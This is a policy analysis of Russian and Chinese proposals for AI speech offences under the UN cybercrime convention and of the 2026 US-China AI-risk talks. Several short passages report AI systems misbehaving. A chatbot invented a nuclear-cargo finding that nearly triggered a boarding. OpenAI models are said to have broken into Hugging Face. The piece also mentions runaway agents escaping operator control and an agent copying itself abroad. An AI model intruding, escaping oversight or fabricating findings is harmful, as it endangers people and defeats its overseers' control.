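The loosening of these laws has also been mostly a domestic process. In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's government brought about 7,000 cases under its Digital Security Act between 2018 and early 2023, by its own law minister's count, and replaced the act with a similar one in 2023. The interim government that followed the uprising of August 2024 dropped several of the speech offences in 2025, although no treaty required it to. Vesteinsson credits Bangladesh with the largest improvement in the 2026 survey, but adds that more than 280 journalists there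 still faced politicised charges in May 2026, mostly over coverage that seemed too favourable to Hasina's government.

### What researchers cannot yet measure

The UN convention is not yet in force, so no government has requested evidence from another under it. No study can yet show whether it helps convict fraudsters or bloggers, or how often states refuse requests that look political. Supporters and critics base their claims on the text, the records of the governments involved, and comparisons with other treaties.

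Some effects of the Convention could be visible fairly soon after it enters into force. For example, parliaments might raise the maximum sentence for speech offences to four years or more. Researchers could compare countries that join with similar countries that do not, and check whether any increases came before or after ratification. They could also record how often ministers and prosecutors cite the Convention when they defend an arrest. Neither test would be conclusive, because governments choose whether to join, and Vreeland's work on torture suggests that this choice may reflect how they plan to treat their opponents.

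The requests will be harder to study because states normally keep them confidential. The UN's treaty against organised crime has applied the same four-year threshold since 2003, and governments have published little about their requests under it.

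## The proposed protocol: Russian and Chinese drafts on AI crimes

China wants to make it an international crime to spread false information with AI. Russia wants to outlaw the criminal use of AI, along with extremism, public disorder and some statements about history. Both have submitted proposals for a protocol to the Convention, and talks on it open in Vienna on 18 January 2027. The United States opposes any protocol, while the EU and several other governments first want proof that the Convention leaves a gap. Neither proposal could bind anyone soon, because the Convention has three parties and needs 60 before they can adopt a protocol.

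### The mandate and the 60-party rule

The talks follow from General Assembly resolution 79/243, which adopted the Convention in December 2024. Under the United Nations' *Draft resolution for consideration by the General Assembly* (2024), which negotiators sent to the Assembly, the committee that wrote the Convention continues its work "with a view to negotiating a draft protocol". It meets for ten days in Vienna and ten more in New York the following calendar year, then submits "the outcomes" to the conference of the Convention's parties.

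Russia can read this wording as an instruction to produce a protocol. Opponents can reply that the resolution mentions new offences only "as appropriate", and that an "outcome" could be a report that nobody agreed to. The committee also has only two sessions to write the protocol, whereas it took eight sessions of about two weeks each to write the Convention.

The same committee got stuck in January 2026 on the easier subject of outside observers. Ian Tennant of GI-TOC described a procedural process that had stalled during a UN budget crisis. Outside groups can at least attend the protocol talks, as UNODC invites interested organisations to take part in the committee's work, but the UN will not write visa letters for their representatives. The plenary meetings will also be webcast publicly, according to the UN registration page.

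Any text that the committee approves goes to the conference. Under the Convention (United Nations, 2024), the conference may consider a protocol for adoption only when at least 60 states have joined the Convention. It must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, it can adopt the protocol by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting.

The Russian journalist Alexander Antipov (2026) notes in *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН* that this is a higher threshold than the 40 ratifications the Convention itself needs to enter into force. The UN's treaty against organised crime also needed 40, and took more than two and a half years to get them.

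### Russia's draft

Russia presented a draft protocol to the UN's crime commission in Vienna in June 2026. Anjum and Abdalla report that it covers terrorism, extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content, trafficking in people, arms and drugs, inducing suicide, misuse of personal data, and the criminal use of AI. Most of these subjects were in the draft that Russia failed to get adopted between 2021 and 2024, but the AI offence is newer. In February 2026 Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would like agreements on AI regulation modelled on the cybercrime convention, according to TASS's *Russia interested to reach agreements in AI sphere with partners*.

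#### Criminal use of AI

It is strange to create a separate offence of using AI for criminal purposes. Fraud committed with AI is already a crime, and most countries have no separate offence of using a car or a telephone for criminal purposes. If legislators want a heavier sentence when AI lets one person cheat thousands, they could raise the penalty for fraud without creating a new offence.

The larger difficulty is what "criminal" means. If it refers to each country's own law, anything a country punishes becomes an AI crime under the protocol when the offender used a chatbot or an image generator. In a country that jails people for insulting the president, an AI-generated cartoon mocking him would qualify. If it refers only to crimes listed in the treaty, the AI offence adds very little.

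*Генпрокуратура предложила расширить в конвенции ООН перечень киберпреступлений* (2026), published by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports that Sergei Plokhov of the Prosecutor General's Office wants the protocol to define "artificial intelligence", "artificial intelligence technologies" and "critical information infrastructure". These definitions might help a little, but the dispute is mostly about what counts as criminal, which a good definition of AI would not settle.

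#### Extremism and public disorder

Negotiators could have made the extremism offence easier to accept by limiting it to violence, as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation did in 2001, but Russia has ruled that out. According to a United Nations transcript, its representative told the Security Council on 5 August 2026 that it was a "dangerous fallacy" to think extremism is a threat only when it turns violent. He accused some Western countries of pressing this narrow concept on developing countries while punishing every form of extremism at home.

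The United States used the word differently at the same meeting. Its representative listed "violent left-wing extremists" among his country's three priority threats and asked other governments to share information about far-left networks. So two governments asking for help against extremists may mean quite different people, even when one specifies violence.

A public-disorder offence could also be used against peaceful protesters. In 2019 Russian investigators opened a "mass disorder" case over largely peaceful demonstrations in Moscow against the exclusion of opposition candidates from a city election. They later dropped the charge against several people. If a treaty included such an offence, organisers who posted the time and place of a protest online from abroad could face similar charges.

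#### History

Grigory Lukyantsev, the Russian Foreign Ministry's human rights commissioner, said in РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026) that Russia's list includes "rehabilitation of Nazism" and justifying genocide. This may look like common ground with the several European countries that have laws on Holocaust denial.

Russia's own law on rehabilitating Nazism goes much further, because it also covers false statements about what the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. In 2016 a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin, a car mechanic, 200,000 roubles for reposting a text which said that the communists and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Soviet troops did invade eastern Poland that September, 16 days after the Germans, but Russia's Supreme Court upheld the fine. The case shows why the choice of judge matters when a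 law punishes false statements.

#### The catch-all clause and new police powers

Anjum and Abdalla also describe a provision that would preserve the criminalisation of other intentional unlawful acts that are committed through computer systems and cause substantial harm. Criminal treaties usually include such a clause to reassure governments that a short list of offences does not stop them from punishing more at home. The clause is harmless if it only leaves national law alone. If it also makes the extra acts offences under the protocol, each government can write its own list, and negotiating the other articles becomes pointless. The negotiators should be able to settle this with one sentence stating that other parties owe no help with such acts beyond what the Convention already requires.

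The proposals that accompany the draft would add electronic surveillance and online undercover operations. The UN's 2000 treaty against organised crime already encourages states to use both where they think it appropriate, but their effect depends on the offences they cover. Posing as a buyer in an online drug market is ordinary police work. If those offences included extremism, the same power would support an officer who joins an exile group's private chat under a false name.

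### What Russia is worried about

Much of Lukyantsev's case concerned children and teenagers. He said that extremist and terrorist groups recruit young people through social networks and online games, and that some recruits end up in forced labour. He also listed material promoting suicide, self-harm and drugs, along with cyberbullying and sexual violence. Antipov reports that the ministry wants further international mechanisms against these threats.

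Western governments share much of this fear. The FBI has warned about online networks that groom children and push them to hurt themselves. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of recruiting teenagers through messaging apps for arson and sabotage, and in September 2025 Dutch police arrested two 17-year-old boys on suspicion of spying for pro-Russian hackers who had contacted them on Telegram. If Russia's draft were law and Russia had joined it, the Netherlands could ask Moscow for evidence about those hackers, but Moscow would probably not provide it.

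An offence of recruiting a child into crime would still be reasonable to propose, and it need not depend on anyone's view of speech. Every member of the International Labour Organization, including Russia, China and the United States, has ratified a 1999 convention that requires it to prohibit the use of children for illicit activities such as drug trafficking. Negotiators could build on that with an offence limited to one act, an adult persuading a child online to commit a serious crime. It would cover recruiting a child to set fire to a railway signal box, whichever government was behind it.

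"Protecting young people from harmful information" is a much wider aim, which Lukyantsev called a condition of their right to safe development. Russia has banned what it calls propaganda for "non-traditional sexual relations" among minors since 2013, and in 2023 its Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist. A government with those laws could use a clause on harmful or extremist material for children against a website that offers advice to gay teenagers.

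Russia also has some outside support on terrorism. At the August meeting, UN counterterrorism officials told the Council that terrorist groups were using AI tools, encrypted messages and gaming platforms to spread propaganda, recruit and raise money. Russia's representative cited this as evidence that a protocol was needed. The UN officials called for more cooperation and better national capacity, but in the parts of their briefings on AI they did not ask for a new offence. Most terrorist crimes would already fall under the Convention's rules on sharing electronic evidence.

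Lukyantsev raised one danger specific to AI, that people could influence search algorithms and chatbots' answers to promote convenient interpretations of events and steer public opinion. In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, accused a Moscow-based network called Pravda of doing this by flooding the web with articles for AI systems to absorb. Other researchers found a smaller effect. Both sides are probably sincere in their concern, but an offence would have to distinguish manipulation from publishing many articles that a government dislikes. Breaking into a computer to alter a model's training data is already a crime under the Convention.

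### China's proposal

China submitted its proposal in August. Anjum and Abdalla report that it covers terrorism, extortion, prohibited goods, online gambling, intellectual property and AI, but does not include an extremism offence. The AI article would punish the intentional spread of false information using AI.

China's list reflects a real problem with organised online crime. Gangs in Southeast Asia run large compounds where workers, many of them held captive, defraud strangers online. Chinese citizens are among both the victims and the captives. In September 2025 a Chinese court sentenced 11 members of one family network to death for crimes connected with compounds in Myanmar. The United States faces the same problem. Its representative told the crime commission in June that Americans lost more than $10 billion in 2024 to scam operations based in the region, according to the United Nations'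 *CCPCJ35* (2026), an automatic transcript. He described an 82-year-old man who killed himself after losing his savings in a cryptocurrency fraud.

Both governments therefore want foreign police to shut down scam compounds, and both want electronic evidence from abroad. The Convention already covers online fraud, though a scam article in the protocol might add useful detail, for instance on cryptocurrency. Fighting scams doesn't require a rule on false information in general, because a scammer's lies are criminal as a way of taking someone's money.

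#### Liability for companies

China also proposes that firms could be liable for providing advertising, technical support or payment services for a crime if they knew, or should have known, what the customer was doing. The list of services closely follows an article of China's criminal code on helping online crime, but that article requires the helper to know of the crime.

The Convention already requires states to punish people who intentionally take part in its offences as accomplices, so it can already cover a payment company that knowingly serves scammers. "Should have known" is a lower standard, closer to negligence. There is a decent argument for it in scam cases, because a firm that processes hundreds of suspicious transfers can otherwise avoid liability by never asking about them. American courts are cautious about going that far. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in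 a civil case, that Twitter was not liable for aiding an Islamic State attack merely because it knew that the group's supporters used its platform.

The clause is more dangerous when combined with the article on false information. Most AI companies provide technical services, and all of them know that some users generate falsehoods. If a company could be liable for a rumour that it should have foreseen, it would be safest to make its model either refuse to discuss politics or follow the official account in each country. A treaty with both provisions could push foreign companies towards the caution of Chinese ones, even in countries that have no list of banned political content.

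### The wording of an AI falsehood offence

This proposal is narrower than China's from 2023, which covered false information produced by any means. But the restriction to AI excludes less than it seems to, because people use AI to translate posts, correct grammar and sharpen photographs, and a prosecutor could often find some such use. There is no obvious reason why editing a rumour with a chatbot should make it a crime.

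#### What counts as false

A fake recording is the easiest case to judge, since an expert can often show that the person never spoke the words. An AI-written article accusing ministers of theft is harder, because it mixes facts with inferences, and the government may hold the evidence needed to check the accusation. Forecasts, opinions and jokes are not clearly true or false.

"Intentional" could also mean either that the person meant to post the item, which would catch someone who honestly believed it, or that the person knew it was false. China's own criminal code is narrower than a loosely worded treaty article would be. It punishes people who knowingly spread invented reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters or police emergencies, and only when this seriously disturbs social order. Copying those limits into the protocol would remove much of the objection, although Chinese police also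 punish rumours with short detentions that need no trial.

Democracies cannot object in principle to all such offences, because some have similar ones. Britain has an offence of sending knowingly false messages, and American law punishes hoaxes about bombs and terrorist attacks. An article might pass the test in Article 19 of the Covenant if it covered only fabricated recordings that the offender knew were false and meant to cause a panic or a run on a bank. The US government could still have constitutional doubts about the bank-run provision.

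#### Who decides

The courts of the prosecuting state would decide whether a statement was false. A state that received a request for evidence would normally rely on the requesting government's account of the facts, and no equivalent of Interpol's reviewers would check it.

That arrangement is risky when the government is both the accuser and the subject of the statement, as it was when San Luis Potosí arrested two journalists over a video about its governor. A protocol could require independent forensic evidence before any arrest or request, but neither Russia nor China has a record of supporting outside checks on its prosecutors.

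#### What the Convention already covers

Anjum and Abdalla point out that the Convention uses technologically neutral terms, so its offences apply whether or not the offender used AI. The gaps are therefore in the types of conduct it covers.

| Act committed with AI | Position under the Convention |
|---|---|
| Cloning a relative's voice to take a pensioner's savings | Covered as fraud |
| Directing an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers | Covered as illegal access |
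| Generating a false land record to use as a genuine one | Covered as forgery |
| Publishing a fake sexual image of a real adult | Probably not covered |
| Generating a sexual picture of an invented child | Each state may choose |
| Faking a bank's announcement only to frighten depositors | No clear offence |
| Persuading a child to commit arson | No specific offence, but arson is usually a serious crime |
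| Faking a leader's resignation | No offence unless it serves a fraud |

The first three rows cover most of the uses of AI that frighten ordinary people. The case for an addition is strongest for fake sexual images, because the victims are identifiable and the United States, the EU and China already restrict such images.

Many of the acts that Russia and China want to add already fall under the Convention's evidence rules without being listed, because national law makes them punishable by four years or more in prison. Russia's offence of rehabilitating Nazism carries up to five years when committed online, and the gravest form of China's rumour offence carries up to seven. Russia and China could therefore request electronic evidence in those cases without a protocol. A protocol would require its parties to make these acts crimes, so they could no longer refuse each other's requests for lack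 of dual criminality. The drafters could also extend the Convention's extradition rules to these offences.

#### The resignation video

Suppose an exile in Germany makes the video of her home country's leader falsely announcing his resignation, and posts it as real. The Convention has no offence for this, so Germany could refuse a request for her account details if the video broke no German law. China's article appears to cover it. If Germany and her home country had both joined a protocol containing that article, Germany would have to make the act a crime, and could refuse the request only on another ground, such as that the prosecution was punishing her for her political opinions. If she labelled the video "AI-made satire", she could argue that it deceived nobody and so was not false information. That defence might work in Germany, but China's own rules on AI content have no exception for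 satire, and its article, as Anjum and Abdalla describe it, mentions none. Russia's draft might cover the video with or without the label. If people celebrated in the streets, a prosecutor could accuse her of organising public disorder, and her use of AI might support a further charge.

### How other governments replied

The United States argues that the talks are premature because the Convention is untested and not in force. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that Washington wants delegates to decide whether a protocol is necessary before they discuss its contents. At the crime commission, the US representative said his government "sees no case for a protocol" and would reject attempts to widen the definition of cybercrime to serve "authoritarian agendas".

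Precedent weakens the timing objection. The UN adopted the organised crime treaty's protocols on human trafficking, migrant smuggling and firearms before that treaty was in force. The Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention's protocol on racist material for signature in January 2003, about 18 months before the convention took effect, and that protocol dealt with speech. But these protocols had limited subjects, and most of the states that negotiated the racism protocol answered to the same human rights court. The American argument seems stronger in the form GI-TOC gave it in mid-2024, when it warned of the risks of adding a protocol on "additional crimes" at a late stage, while the Convention's own text was still in dispute.

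Other sceptics have been less absolute. The EU and its members, replying in September, asked for an evidence-based assessment of gaps and said that any new offence should be clearly defined and confined to cyber-specific conduct. Britain proposed that supporters of a new offence should have to show that neither the Convention nor any other international agreement covers the problem. New Zealand argued that a new technology or a new criminal threat does not by itself justify more treaty obligations.

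Norway's submission offers the most useful test for AI. It cautions against creating an offence if using computers does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct, or if an existing agreement already covers it. Voice cloning probably changes the scale of fraud, but the fraud article already covers it. Fake sexual images pass both parts of the test, because AI has made them easy to produce and the Convention's article on intimate images appears to omit them. Political deepfakes pass the first part, and no global treaty covers them, so Norway's test alone would not exclude China's article. The objection to that article has to rest on the EU's demand for a clear definition.

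Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador support continuing the talks but want a limited protocol. Brazil warned against adding offences that lack enough international agreement, and drew attention to technology-facilitated violence against women and children. Ecuador suggested a structure covering emerging offences, digital evidence, cooperation with companies, proportionality and human rights, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*. Neither Russia nor its opponents can assemble two-thirds of the votes without countries like these.

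### Votes and likely coalitions

The committee again needs a two-thirds majority if delegates cannot reach consensus, and the final votes of August 2024 suggest Russia is far from one. The motion that came closest to passing, on child sexual abuse material, won only about 35% of the votes cast.

Those votes were on deleting parts of a finished compromise, and many governments may have opposed the deletions to avoid reopening it. A new proposal on terrorism, drugs or scams would attract more support. Russia's likeliest allies are the states that backed Iran's opposition to human rights references in January 2024. Besides Russia, GI-TOC (2024) lists China, India, Pakistan, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua, Syria, Eritrea and Yemen. Caribbean states spoke on the other side. The listed states would be the core of a coalition, but Russia and China would still need much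 of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where governments have mostly asked for help against fraud. At the June meeting, Ghana's representative described the country's cybercrime as largely financial and asked for training and technical assistance.

In the conference, the balance could be different because only parties to the Convention may vote. The United States can argue against a protocol in the committee but could not vote against one in the conference unless it joined the Convention. If exactly 60 parties voted, 21 could block a protocol. Eighteen EU members have signed the Convention, and Britain, Canada, Australia and Norway would bring the group to 22, but they would all have to ratify first. If all 95 signatories became parties and voted, a blocking group would need 32.

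Campaigners have urged democracies to stay out of the Convention because of its weak safeguards, but if they do, the parties that decide on a protocol will be more authoritarian. Democracies could also join the Convention but not the protocol, as the United States did with the Budapest Convention and its protocol on racism. That would protect people within their borders, but it would leave a group of mainly authoritarian states cooperating against "extremists" under a UN treaty, much as members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation already do under their own agreements.

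Kenneth Propp, a former US State Department lawyer, argued in December 2026 that the January meeting gives Russia another opening for its agenda of controlling information. He also expects countries to ratify the Convention slowly. Both judgements seem right, but slow ratification limits Russia's opening, since the earliest possible vote on a protocol is probably years away. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, advises governments that oppose Russia's treaties to build coalitions on substance before anyone calls a vote, and to offer a credible answer to rising cyber insecurity. By that advice, flat rejection is a poor American strategy. Ghana or Nigeria would have more reason to resist an extremism article if the alternative were help against scams rather than just an end to the talks.

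The January session will most likely produce a long list of proposals with no agreement on which to keep. A deal on fake sexual images, child recruitment and scams is possible later if Russia and China accept a short list again, as they did in 2024. Russia may not, since it accepted the 2024 list partly in return for these talks.

Governments can use the drafts without waiting for a protocol. Jordan cited an Arab treaty to defend its cybercrime law. Similarly, a justice minister who wants to punish AI-made "false information" could already cite proposals that a UN committee is considering, and leave out that other governments have objected to them.

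## The US-China talks on AI risk in 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments published these commitments in almost the same words. After a meeting in November, American officials announced two more commitments, to "minimum guardrails" for AI and to human involvement in major military decisions, but neither appears in China's published account of the meeting. None of the commitments deals with speech, though the talks do cover "non-state actors", and the two governments disagree about who counts as one.

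### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. They issued no joint statement. According to the American account, the US side raised the misuse of AI, including by China. In its own account, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, mainly export controls on advanced chips.

Six months later the leaders reached a more definite agreement. After Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the two men had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an easy promise, since neither government had said it wanted a machine to make that decision.

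The Lima wording covers the decision but not the software that informs it. If an AI system wrongly reported that missiles were on their way and a president had ten minutes to respond, he could order a strike without breaking the commitment, because a human would have made the decision.

Outsiders can check very little about whether the US and China are keeping their promise of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, which suggests the US government meant its promise. China keeps its nuclear command arrangements secret. Both governments probably keep the promise, because neither leader would want to hand that power to AI.

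### From Beijing to a trade meeting in New York

President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. The two governments signed nothing on AI guardrails (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*), but they agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

Those talks began four months later as part of a trade negotiation, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each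 country to notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security.

Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, whereas tariff negotiators led the New York talks. This gives the AI dialogue powerful sponsors who meet often, but also ties it to a trade truce that expires in January 2027 unless the leaders extend it again.

The two sides kept some disputes out of the talks. On 8 September, US agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of training their models on the output of American models, but China still attended. The US trade representative said that controls on chip exports were not on the agenda. Both points come from *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

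The same commentary retells a CNN report, published two days before the New York meeting, about a near miss in the spring. An American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found the error. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The timing suggests that the story helped produce the incident channel, but neither government has confirmed a link.

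A rule on human control would not have prevented the boarding, because a human was involved in that decision all along and nearly made it on the basis of an invented fact. A channel might have helped afterwards by letting Washington explain quickly that it had made a mistake.

### The Washington summit and the incident channel

On 24 September, the day of their White House summit, Trump and Xi publicly described their views on AI differently. According to Roytburg, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. A few hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

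The two governments' written statements were less contradictory. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints them together. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another session in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The US and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. The disagreement is harmless here, but it shows how one government's summary can overstate what the other accepted.

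Neither statement defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. According to 虎嗅网, the governments had also not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. China wants a reciprocal arrangement in which the United States can't set the threshold alone.

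The threshold matters because AI incidents are common. The commentary cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems slipping out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July. Reporting every case in July would have meant about ten alerts a day. Reporting only cases that had killed someone would make the channel useless as a warning system.

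It is also uncertain whether officials would answer a call in a crisis. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take his calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, and China's foreign ministry said they would sign a memorandum on it, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

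### Shenzhen: guardrails without a definition

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

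Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Trump told NBC they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

The next day Bessent described a firmer result. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

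China's official account confirms much less. *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026) carries a Xinhua report in which Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. Beijing may well accept what Bessent described, since it fits Xi's words and the Lima statement. But if American officials later accused China of breaking the promise, they would have no Chinese text to quote.

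Bessent's description contains two rules. The first, requiring a human in any military decision, would rule out some equipment already in service, such as the American Phalanx gun, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. The second, banning autonomy in "major" actions, would allow the gun but require someone to define which actions are major.

In a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China called for a ban on "unacceptable" ones, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would constrain almost nobody. To count as unacceptable, a weapon had to be lethal, operate with no human intervention at any stage, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and evolve beyond human expectations by learning. Hardly any army would want to buy a weapon with all five features.

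On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026), a law professor writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the AI dialogue's November session as only scheduled, and neither government appears to have announced a result. He argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

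| Commitment | Who has stated it | Sign that it is being kept |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Both | National laws or doctrine that say so |
| Regular AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both | Announced sessions with named participants |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both | Named contact points, test calls and a prompt reply in a real incident |
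| Exchange of methods for testing models | United States, as an expectation | Published methods, or tests that both sides run |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | United States | None until someone defines them |
| Humans involved in major military actions (November 2026) | United States | A matching Chinese statement, then military orders on both sides |

The incident channel is the most promising of these as a workable agreement, because a government can tell whether its call has gone through. It does not yet qualify, because neither side has published the channel's terms.

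### Why these subjects were easier than speech

According to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent said he wanted to discuss runaway agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and escape their operators' control) and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace, in September. Press reports also listed autonomous weapons and the misuse of open models, which anyone can download and modify.

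A runaway AI agent threatens both governments, whatever their views on political criticism. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An official in Beijing could find that alarming without sharing American views on free speech. As with hijacking and hacking, people can establish what happened without judging the content of a message.

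Open models are a more awkward subject because the two countries have different commercial interests. The best open models are Chinese, and the leading American companies mostly sell closed ones. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models blocked his team's attempt to use them to defend itself, so it used an open Chinese model. A rule against releasing dangerous open models would therefore mainly affect China and could also take a tool away from defenders. China could reasonably suspect that an American proposal for such a rule was aimed at its industry.

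None of the published statements from 2024 to 2026 lists disinformation or harmful content as a topic. The closest they come is the American complaint in Geneva about "misuse", which could have included Chinese influence campaigns. Elsewhere, China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation. Leaving the subject out of the talks suited both sides. The Trump administration had attacked even European content rules as censorship, and China would not have welcomed American questions about its own list of banned output.

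Content could still come up through the incident channel. If a fake video showed Trump or Xi announcing his resignation or ordering an attack on Taiwan, his government would have good reason to tell the other at once that the video was fake. The two sides would not need to agree on whether making it was a crime. China might also use the channel to complain that an exile had made a satirical clip with an American model, but nothing in the published terms would oblige the United States to identify the exile. So far, the channel gives censors no practical help of the kind a treaty on sharing evidence would.

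The two governments are also cooperating on some of the crimes that China wants a UN protocol to cover. In Shenzhen, Xi said that their joint work against telephone and online fraud had produced good results. They did this work without first agreeing on what counts as false information.

### Who is a non-state actor?

The neutral-sounding phrase "non-state actor" can cover a terrorist cell, a ransomware gang, an exile organisation or a group of programmers. Washington and Beijing would both include the first two, but they would disagree about many of the others, and sometimes about whether a group of hackers is independent of the state.

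Uyghur groups are the clearest example. In 2002 the United States sanctioned the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, a militant group that China blamed for many attacks. In 2020 it removed the group from one of its terrorist lists, saying there had been no credible evidence that it still existed for more than a decade. China protested and still describes the group as a serious threat. China has also labelled exile campaigners, including the Uyghur leader Dolkun Isa, as terrorists.

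Software can raise the same problem. Engineers linked to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans as an "evil cult", developed Freegate, a program for getting past China's internet filters. American government broadcasters have helped fund it. Chinese security officials could easily see its makers as hostile non-state actors in cyberspace, while Washington has treated them as partners. If such a group used AI to improve its software, China might consider it an incident that the United States would consider a success.

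The United States has also broadened its use of the terrorist label. In 2025 it designated several Latin American drug cartels as terrorist organisations, and later four far-left groups in Europe. An American request for help against terrorists using AI could therefore involve people whom Chinese officials regard as ordinary criminals or as no concern of China's.

Washington may also say that a group works for the Chinese state while Beijing denies it. US agencies say that hackers they call Volt Typhoon have hidden in the networks of US power and water companies on China's behalf. In 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity centre said the group was a ransomware gang. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. An alert about "non-state" misuse would not help in such a case, because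 the government receiving it might be sponsoring the attack.

Cooperation between the United States and China against loosely defined terrorists has gone wrong before. In 2002 the United States let Chinese officials question Uyghur prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, according to a review by the US Justice Department's inspector general. The US government eventually conceded that the Uyghurs it still held there were not enemy combatants. If the AI talks move from discussing non-state actors to exchanging names, exiles could again be wrongly treated as terrorists.

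The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has run unofficial talks on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019. Participants have studied the risks of non-state actors using AI and compared how each side uses basic AI terms. Unofficial groups can compare terms more easily than ministers can, because nobody has to act on a draft definition. In October 2026, participants at a Brookings event discussed practical steps for the official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

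The governments could avoid the problem by naming dangerous acts instead of dangerous people. At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and adding ways to verify them later. The incident channel could take the same approach, which would not require a shared list of terrorists. One government might warn the other that someone had used a model to design a pathogen, or that an agent had copied itself onto computers in the other's country.

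### Do the two governments fear the same thing?

Supporters of the talks don't claim that the two governments share a view of AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Hotlines between the two militaries failed partly because China treated answering as a favour it could withdraw. Routine calls between technical staff might be harder to withdraw, though a serious quarrel over Taiwan could still disrupt them.

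Former US officials made a more self-interested case to Chow, saying that AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. But Chinese officials also learn about America's, since an exchange on how to test a model for dangerous abilities could reveal what American models can do, or which tests a developer should learn to pass.

Sceptics put more weight on the race between the two countries. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, has argued for keeping strict controls on chips because Chinese companies cannot make enough good chips themselves. On that view, the American lead does more for security than a promise nobody can check, and talks become harmful if China can trade its attendance for chips. Bessent accepts part of this argument. He has said there should be "no illusions" about the differences between the two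 countries, and that a lead for American laboratories is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

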